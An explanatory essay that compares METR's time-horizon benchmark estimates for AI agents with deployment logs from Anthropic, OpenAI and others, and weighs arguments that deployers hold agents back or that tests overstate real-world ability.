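# How long AI agents can work alone in tests and how long they are left alone in use

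## What the tests measure and what the usage logs measure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a command or edits a file, receives the result, and continues to the next step until the job ends or a person steps in. Researchers estimate how much work an agent can do alone from two kinds of evidence. In laboratory tests, they give agents a fixed set of tasks and count the ones the agents finish. Usage logs record how long customers' agents work between one human instruction and the next.

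Tests and usage logs give very different numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared them in a study of its own usage data. In tests, its model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, which means that it should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. A turn runs from a human input until the agent stops or asks something, or a person interrupts it.

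The five-hour figure is the size of a job, measured by how long it would take a human, while the forty-two-minute figure is how long a program ran. Anyone who argues from the gap between them has to account for this difference. Some observers think the gap shows that deployers, the firms and users who put agents to work, hold them back from jobs they could do. Others think the tests overstate what agents can do, or that some agents already run for longer than their reliability justifies.

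### How METR computes a time horizon

The five-hour figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which begins by timing people on a set of tasks. The original set had 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script, take a person seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. In a 56-minute task, the person works out from examples how to convert one data format to another and writes a script to do it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing code for graphics chips.

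METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asked them to work fast. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human task time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable timings and used researchers' estimates instead.

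Agents then attempt the same tasks. The agent in a test is a model plus a harness, the software that runs its loop, gives it tools and manages its memory. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first test harnesses on a small development set and fix spurious failures. This is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance. They then run the agent six times independently on each task in a separate, larger set, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. Each run is marked pass or fail. Where a task is scored on a scale, the pass mark represents human performance. On seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, for example, it is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

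The last step fits a curve to the passes and fails. Kwa and colleagues model the probability that an agent completes a task as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where *t* is the human task time, and *h* and *β* are two numbers that the fit chooses separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, *β* is the drop in the log-odds of success each time the task doubles in length. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure; 50% is 0 and 80% is about 1.39.)

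The 80% horizon is the task length below *h* at which the log-odds of success reach 1.39, which is 1.39/*β* halvings down from *h*. With a slope of 0.6, that is 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, as the 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Opus 4.5 had an unusually large gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. That ratio is almost eleven, or 3.4 halvings, which implies a slope of about 0.4.

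Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore perform quite differently on tasks of other lengths. The table shows the predicted success rate under each slope for a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Human task time | Success at slope 0.6 | Success at slope 0.405 (Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 89% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
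| 20 hours | 23% | 30% |

On a ten-minute job the flatter curve means more than twice as many failures, and on a twenty-hour job it means somewhat more successes. But the 27-minute figure doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was unreliable on short work. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, in a later list of cautions for METR, pointed out that the fit has only two parameters, so it can't follow the top and the bottom of the success curve separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole fitted curve flattens and the 80% horizon can go down, even when the model does no worse on short tasks.

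The 80% figure has another weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve in place of the straight line in log *t*. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for the AI systems than one that takes a couple of minutes. Outside that range, the curve is close to the straight line METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Opus 4.5's 80% point lies in the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate moves it a long way, so I would put little weight on its exact value.

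The 50% time horizon is also a rough estimate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, partly because there were few long tasks and partly because a model can do well on some tasks and badly on others of the same length. A 50% success rate at two hours is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

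The human completion times add error of their own. About half of the 558 timed attempts on the longer tasks failed, and METR leaves failed attempts out of the average on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, the horizons rose by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth trend barely changed in any of these variants. METR's horizons are much better evidence of how models compare with one another than of how long a task any one model can complete.

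### What the test setting leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and the agent has nobody to ask. The suite behind the Opus 4.5 figure contained no task that involved an exchange with a human, so its horizons don't measure what an agent could do if the person who set the job occasionally answered a question. Nothing real depends on the outcome either. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the whole method, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from ordinary work: automatic scoring, no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few limits on resources, and few tasks that punish a mistake. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test fails one run of six, but the same mistake in a company's live system can cost far more than the job was worth.

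The people METR timed lacked background knowledge of each project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, and were slower than someone who knew it. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a competent outsider two hours, but might take twenty minutes for the person who would otherwise do it.

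METR also restricts what counts as a long task. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The parts of a long task must depend on one another, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a fault that can be understood only in light of the earlier ones. Deployed agents get plenty of divisible work, and an agent can spend hours on it without attempting anything METR would call long.

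### The level in November 2026

Estimates have since passed five hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 before. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. Estimating a horizon requires some tasks that the model passes and some that it fails, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest in the suite, so the suite could not put a firm upper limit on its horizon. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

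METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. According to The Information's report of the result, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR counts 167 working hours to a month, so a week is a little under 40 hours.

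That figure is second-hand, and Faisal gives no confidence interval for it. The interval might be wide, since the one for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In the 2025 paper, the human times for most tasks came from timed attempts, and those for 21 tasks were estimates. Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Estimates are more practical because timing several experts on week-long tasks takes months of skilled labour. But if the estimators misjudge long tasks in a consistent direction, every horizon at the top of the range will be skewed. The METR staff member who wrote the earlier cautions had passed on a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks already lacked timings, and that a bias there could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025.

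In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers found none of the designs good enough to use. They still gave Claude Opus 5.5 a rating that METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. Neither account explains how a design can be borderline acceptable but not usable. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few open-ended tasks to show a trend. For now, the working-week figure applies to technical work that can be checked, and there is no comparable figure in hours for tasks that need judgement.

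### What a deployment log records

A company that runs an agent as a product has a different kind of data. Its servers record the time of each message, agent command, permission request, and interruption. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a web application's login system to a new software library. The agent works for 9 minutes, then stops to ask which of two password formats to keep. The developer answers. The agent works for another 14 minutes and asks for permission to change the user database. The developer grants it, and 6 minutes later the agent reports that it has finished.

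The log of this job shows three turns, of 9, 14 and 6 minutes. The run time, which is the clock time during which the agent worked, is 29 minutes. There were two check-ins, which are points where a person answers, approves, corrects or redirects the agent during a task. An analyst can use many such records to describe exercised autonomy, which is how far deployed agents in fact work without human direction or approval. Measures of it include turn length, the share of actions that a person approves one by one, and the frequency of interruptions. These measures don't necessarily change together. A user who turns off permission requests and watches the screen will have longer turns and perhaps more interruptions, but about as much supervision.

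The log doesn't record how long the job would take a person, which is the measure of task size that METR's method relies on. Nobody timed a person moving that login system, so it might have been an afternoon's work or three days'. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, but the ratio varies too much to estimate the human time by multiplying 29 minutes by a constant. The log also doesn't record whether the job succeeded. The agent reported that it had finished, but the developer may not learn until the following week that some users can't log in. A satisfied reply or an accepted code change suggests success, but it is weaker evidence than meeting the pass mark that METR fixes in advance.

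Even a log with both columns filled in would not produce METR's curve, because users choose which tasks to hand over. Someone who expects an agent to fail at a two-day job won't assign it, or will split it into pieces and send them one at a time, so the failures needed to locate the horizon never happen. METR, by contrast, gives every agent the same tasks, including ones that are too hard for it.

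Unlike a horizon, the 99.9th percentile of turn length also depends on the mix of requests, because it is a position among all turns, most of them short. In a product with a million turns on record, a thousand of them might have lasted longer than 42 minutes. If its users then send another million quick questions and change nothing else, those thousand turns become one in two thousand, and the 99.9th percentile falls below 42 minutes, even though the agents are as capable as before and people trust them with the same long jobs.

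A company can estimate the success rates and hours of human work that its usage logs don't record. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers use coding agents, reports success rates for tasks grouped by the hours of human work they would require. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the hours. Such figures are closer to a horizon than turn lengths are, and they describe work that people wanted done, but an error in either estimate directly affects the result.

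## The case that deployers hold agents back

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) made the fullest case that agents could do more alone than people let them. Miles McCain and colleagues compared the five-hour horizon with the 42-minute turn and argued that Claude Code had a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that "the autonomy models are capable of handling exceeds what they exercise in practice".

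McCain and colleagues concluded that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Their argument starts from the longest turns in Claude Code, which nearly doubled in length in three months. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released a new model. Better models alone would have produced jumps, so something else must have caused part of the growth. Trust is a likely cause, because users gave the agent more freedom the longer they had used it. The extra freedom didn't seem to hurt results, since Anthropic's own staff saw the agent succeed more often on hard tasks while they stepped in less.

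In their account, the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so cautious users are only part of the reason for the shortfall. A user can interrupt, the product can require approval for every command, and the model can stop to ask a question. "Deployers hold agents back" is therefore shorthand for several limits, including the agent's own training.

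### What Anthropic measured

The study uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a session from start to finish. Anthropic measured turn lengths across all interactive use of Claude Code and compared questions and interruptions in 500,000 sessions. From the API, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic couldn't link these calls into sessions, so they show what agents do but not for how long. To protect customers' privacy, Claude classified the records and staff worked with the grouped results.

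The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was just as stable, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggested two reasons for the fall. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work.

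Anthropic studied how behaviour changes with experience among users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, but with experience they let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

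The API data had a similar pattern. Claude rated 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as involving a human, compared with 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to involve a human, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. When Anthropic checked the ratings by hand, Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of calls involving a human are probably lower. The sample also counts calls rather than deployments, so agents that make long series of calls have more weight, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

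Claude Code also stops itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic grouped the reasons from a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing context or correct it | 32% |
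| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A deployer could remove some of these stops by granting more latitude. Users can provide credentials and approvals in advance, and these make up 23% of Claude's stops. Another 48% occur when the agent has to choose between approaches or the request is vague, so it lacks information about what the user wants. If a user told it never to ask, it would work longer per turn but produce the wrong result more often.

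### Whether the longest turns reveal unused capability

The inference from smooth growth works best for a single model. Suppose users let a model run for at most 25 minutes in October and let the same model run for 45 minutes in January. Unless something else changed, the model could presumably have run for 45 minutes in October too, so the extra 20 minutes were unused capability.

Anthropic's curve doesn't show this comparison, because it pools every model and every user. It could also hide a jump, because users switch to a new model over days or weeks and Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average. The company also says it improves Claude Code daily. Steady improvements to the harness would make the agent more capable without a jump and without anyone trusting it more. Anthropic names product improvements as a likely cause of the growth, alongside trust and more ambitious tasks.

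The changing mix of users probably strengthens Anthropic's case. New users tend to send short requests, so if the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose as many of them joined, the longest turns of established users may have grown even faster than the curve shows. A curve for a fixed group of users on a fixed model would show whether they did, but Anthropic's post doesn't include one.

Later data cast some doubt on the smoothness. The newsletter Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* pointed out that the January dip coincided with the doubling of users and that the longest turns recovered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from the company's customers, gives a clearer case. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, its successor, the figure spiked above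 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. The release did affect the longest turns, apparently because users tried longer jobs with the new model, but the turns then returned to the earlier range.

This could mean that users left the new model's extra ability unused, or that the model did the same work faster. Anthropic warns that more capable models and parallel subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts) can shorten turns. Long turns can also contain little work. In a small sample of very long runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

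Independent data support the general pattern in Anthropic's figures. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The table compares the three sources.

| Source | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late September 2025 to February 2026 | about 45 seconds | under 25 to over 45 minutes |
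| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | about 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | February to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The sources differ in users and method. Jellyfish counts idle minutes within a run, and the open-source developers in SWE-chat are early adopters. SWE-chat contains about 229,000 prompts in total, so its percentile depends on fewer than 230 turns.

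Even a perfectly smooth curve would show only that there was slack in October, not how much remained in January, after users had taken some of it up. Readers naturally turn to METR's five-hour figure for that, but Anthropic was inconsistent about whether they should. The main text draws on both Anthropic's measurements and METR's to conclude that "the latitude granted to models in practice lags behind what they can handle". In a footnote, Anthropic says it does not "attempt to reason across these metrics" and included METR's number only for readers who might wonder why Anthropic's was so much lower. The footnote's position is safer because the two measurements use different units.

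The turn lengths also cover only interactive sessions, and people probably give agents the most freedom in non-interactive ones. In a later report, Anthropic acknowledged that non-interactive use is a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. Someone who trusts an agent with an unattended overnight job has good reason to start it from a script. If many of the longest runs start that way, Anthropic's estimate of exercised autonomy is too low and the overhang is smaller than it looks.

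### Trust, habit and default settings

Anthropic describes the rise in auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". Users might well learn from experience which jobs they can hand over, but the curve compares people with few sessions to people with many, and those who dislike an agent tend to stop using it. Suppose 20 of 100 new users turn on auto-approval from the start and the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, the share rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. The people at the far end of the curve are also unusual, because reaching 750 sessions between 19 September and the study's publication in February took about five sessions a day.

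Anthropic mentions default settings as another explanation. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action, so some users who turned this off may just have wanted it off from the start.

Anthropic later published evidence that habit matters as well. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and the company suspected that many were clicking through without reading. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve shell commands in advance, and nearly all of them had at least one rule broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.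 People who stop reading prompts give the agent more latitude without necessarily deciding that it deserves more.

Users were more careful about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, found a similar division. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If users are holding agents back, they do so mostly when choosing goals and approaches. Most had already given up much of their control over individual commands.

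The June study also suggests that users' knowledge of the work explains some of what looks like trust. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, not their experience with Claude Code. The agent typically took about five actions after a novice's prompt and about twelve after an expert's. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions. That compounds to about 40%, compared with a raw difference of 140%, so much of the raw gap comes from what experts work on and who they are. The rest could come from better instructions, and an agent that goes further because its user explained the job well isn't using spare capability of its own.

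The best evidence that product settings cause short runs comes from changing them. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so the agent doesn't wait for a person's approval. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at one customer described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (proposed code changes for colleagues to review). He said only auto mode made this possible. Anthropic's account is clearly right here, because an agent that must wait for permission can't work through the night while everybody is asleep. The story doesn't show how often such runs succeed, and a vendor has good reason to pick a successful one.

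### Fewer interventions and more success

The evidence that autonomy improved results, or at least did not worsen them, comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A better model would produce both changes without any overhang, because it would succeed more often and need less help. Finding unused capability would require giving the same model the same kind of task with more and with less supervision, and checking whether the results held up with less. Anthropic observed its staff at work and didn't run that experiment. The success rate also covers only the hardest of four categories of task, while the intervention figure is an average over sessions. And the post reports that the success rate doubled without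 giving the rates themselves. The rate could have doubled from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, but only the second would make a manager comfortable leaving the agent alone.

Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, but that doesn't rule out its judgments as evidence. Baumann and colleagues also used a language model to rate sessions, and 87.5% scored at least 50 out of 100. When two people rated a sample of 100 sessions, 88 scored at least 50. But users in the same data corrected the agent, reported a failure or rejected its work after about 46% of prompts, so a session with a good rating can still require a lot of steering. The ratings also exclude sessions that nobody logged. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if a further 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average would fall from 73 to 59.

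The definition of success makes a larger difference. In its June study, Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if it had at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests or committed code. Among sessions with users of intermediate or greater expertise, 28–33% met that standard, while 91–92% were at least partly successful. Some sessions without a hard sign surely went fine, since answering a question about existing code produces no commit. Still, whether agents in real use look ready for much more autonomy depends heavily on which measure one uses.

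SWE-chat also conflicts with Anthropic's data, in which the agent stopped more often than people interrupted it. In the SWE-chat logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The difference surprised Baumann and colleagues, who didn't explain it. If their figures are more typical, the agent's own caution is a weaker safeguard than Anthropic thought, and users have to catch more of the mistakes.

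Anthropic has not published new turn lengths in these later reports, but it has measured how much of its own research and development work it delegates to Claude. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company rates this work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" at the second-highest level, where it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, when Anthropic announced the overhang, and was fully autonomous in no area. Staff may have been slow to use the models they had in February, or they may have needed the more capable models that followed. The ratings don't show which.

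### The same view elsewhere in the industry

A month before Anthropic's study, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Another OpenAI report that January compared what AI tools can do with how typical users use them. OpenAI's idea is broader than Anthropic's, because someone who uses a chatbot as a search engine adds to the gap even if no agent is involved and nobody has withheld permission.

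OpenAI's executives repeated the point. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the most advanced users consume seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports that at a February conference the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, described employees who give AI tasks that are too small or far too big. Those who give it tasks that are far too big don't fit the idea that people hold AI back. In The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo and Microsoft's Satya Nadella similarly argue that the models are ahead of the people using them.

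All of these people work for companies that sell AI, and the theory is convenient for them because it blames customers for disappointing use. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, noted that most users turn to ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, he called the talk of a capability gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit". His criticism concerns chatbots and is weaker against Anthropic, whose evidence comes from people who use an agent heavily. But with agents too, customers may be failing to use a capable product, or they may have judged correctly that it doesn't do what they need.

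*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents and asked what they would need before they granted more autonomy. Of roughly 175 answers, 66% mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right and fitting changes to the project, and 59% mentioned being able to limit, observe or undo the agent's actions. At least a quarter mentioned both. Anthropic's account fits developers who would hand over more if they had better controls, because those controls would let agents use ability they already have. It doesn't fit developers who hold back because the agent gets the work wrong, unless they underestimate the agent.

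## The case that tests overstate what agents can do in real work

Developers who give an agent little freedom because it gets the work wrong may have judged it correctly. If so, agents run for minutes at a time because that is roughly as long as they can manage on real jobs, and a time horizon of five hours or a working week holds only for METR's tidy tasks. For a long time, the main evidence for this was small studies and users' complaints. OpenAI's success rates for the jobs its own researchers give to coding agents, first published in September 2026, are much stronger evidence.

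### OpenAI's records of its own research

The September report covers January to July. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of other agents' work, to find out how often tasks succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and its chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 people. The people are a mixed group, because OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a researcher, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects.

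In November OpenAI extended the record to October. These are its estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By METR's formula, with a typical slope of 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on about 91% of tasks in the middle of the shorter band and 84% in the middle of the longer one. But in October OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on more than half of the shorter tasks and nearly two-thirds of the longer ones. The OpenAI figures are averages over very different kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

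The method probably overstates the agents' average performance because it leaves out tasks whose outcome nobody can establish. Often the outcome is unclear because the task had no test to run or number to check, and agents tend to do worse on such work. The classifier may also miss faults that surface later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

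In another respect the count is too strict, because it leaves out some tasks that the agent would have finished alone. A task no longer counts as unaided once a researcher steps in, whatever the reason, and about a fifth of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample seem to have had nothing to do with the quality of the agent's work. Interventions are common at OpenAI, where more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one.

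According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison and cautioned that its figures may have grown partly because researchers changed what they assign to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise says that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

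The effect could be large. Suppose that agents succeed 60% of the time at setting up a routine evaluation and 10% of the time at writing a piece of low-level code, and that both tasks take a person three hours. If routine evaluations make up a quarter of the band in March and 70% of it in October, the band's success rate rises from 22.5% to 45% even though the agents have not improved. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the mix of tasks shifted. But if researchers did learn to send agents the tasks they do well, the October rates overstate how agents would do on a fair sample of research tasks, and the gap between those rates and METR's figures is larger than it looks.

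OpenAI's staff gave mixed accounts of the quality of the agents' work in interviews reported by The Rundown AI. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

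### Naam's 16 minutes and nine minutes

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used such records to estimate 80% horizons and compared them with the benchmark charts. He estimated that agents reach 80% success on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and around nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam describes the chart as very similar to OpenAI's, but it covers a single period, so it shows no trend.

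Naam's benchmark figures come from a rule of thumb. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, about five more points on the index have gone with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so anyone who knows a new model's score can guess its horizon. Naam reports that horizons estimated this way are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's, which puts the estimates at nearly nine hours for OpenAI and a little over six for Google. He claims only that the benchmark is a poor guide to work inside an AI company, not that the charts are wrong about the benchmark.

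Before making the comparison, Naam increased the OpenAI figure to account for failures that aren't the agent's fault. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and agents' tools sometimes break. The correction is fair, but an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to it. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible to finish, even a perfect agent would score only 80%.

The table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's two October rates after removing different shares of impossible tasks, to show how much the result depends on that share. Each rate is placed at the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale. The last column compares the result with the 8.8 hours that Naam's ratio implies.

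| Share of tasks nobody could finish | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 8.8 hours as a multiple of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min | 32 |
| 10% | 3 h | 26 min | 20 |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 44 min | 12 |
| 30% | 5 h 39 min | 77 min | 7 |

The 80% values in the table are extrapolations from a curve based on only two points, and all of them lie below the shortest task in either band. The top row happens to match Naam's adjusted 16 minutes, although his unadjusted figure was lower. Still, the pattern supports the direction of his result. Allowing for impossible tasks can shrink the gap from thirtyfold to tenfold or less, but it doesn't close it. Naam apparently made this correction only for OpenAI, so the difference between its 16 minutes and Google's nine may not mean that Google's agents are worse.

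The gap also looks larger because Naam used an estimate instead of a measurement. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Mythos Preview dates from early 2026, and OpenAI's researchers were probably using newer models by October, so four hours is likely too low for them. Naam's nine-hour estimate may be too high, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR could measure and he applies it beyond them. With the four-hour figure and a 20% allowance for impossible tasks, the gap falls to between five and six times.

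There is also a gap at 50% success, where METR's estimates are steadier. OpenAI's unadjusted October rates give a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, about an eighteenth of a 40-hour working week.

Naam's criticism of forecasts is easier to accept. He finds that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, overestimated by more than a hundred times the length of real tasks that agents could do. He adds that its writers had warned that benchmark times differ from real ones and have since revised their forecasts.

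### Work that a program marks and work that a person marks

Part of the gap comes from METR's reliance on automatic marking. In August 2025, METR tested how much this marking misses. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 real requests for fixes and features from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had completed these requests in 20 minutes to four hours, 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the maintainers' tests.

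The agent's code passed those tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks by hand and found that none produced code the project could accept without substantial extra work.

METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour, and its formula with a typical slope predicts 44% success on a 1.3-hour task. The observed rate was 38%, plus or minus 19 points, so the horizon predicted the test results quite well and the tasks were not unusually hard. The agent also had the information it needed, because the projects discuss everything in public and METR checked that the requests needed no private knowledge. The shortfall came from what maintainers want besides working code. All four reviewed runs that passed every test had inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. In one, the central function was also wrong, although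 the code passed the tests.

METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes, on average, to bring the passing versions up to standard, a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. An agent that does two-thirds of the work is useful, but a maintainer still has to check and finish what it produces. Every one of those runs would count as a full success in an automatic test.

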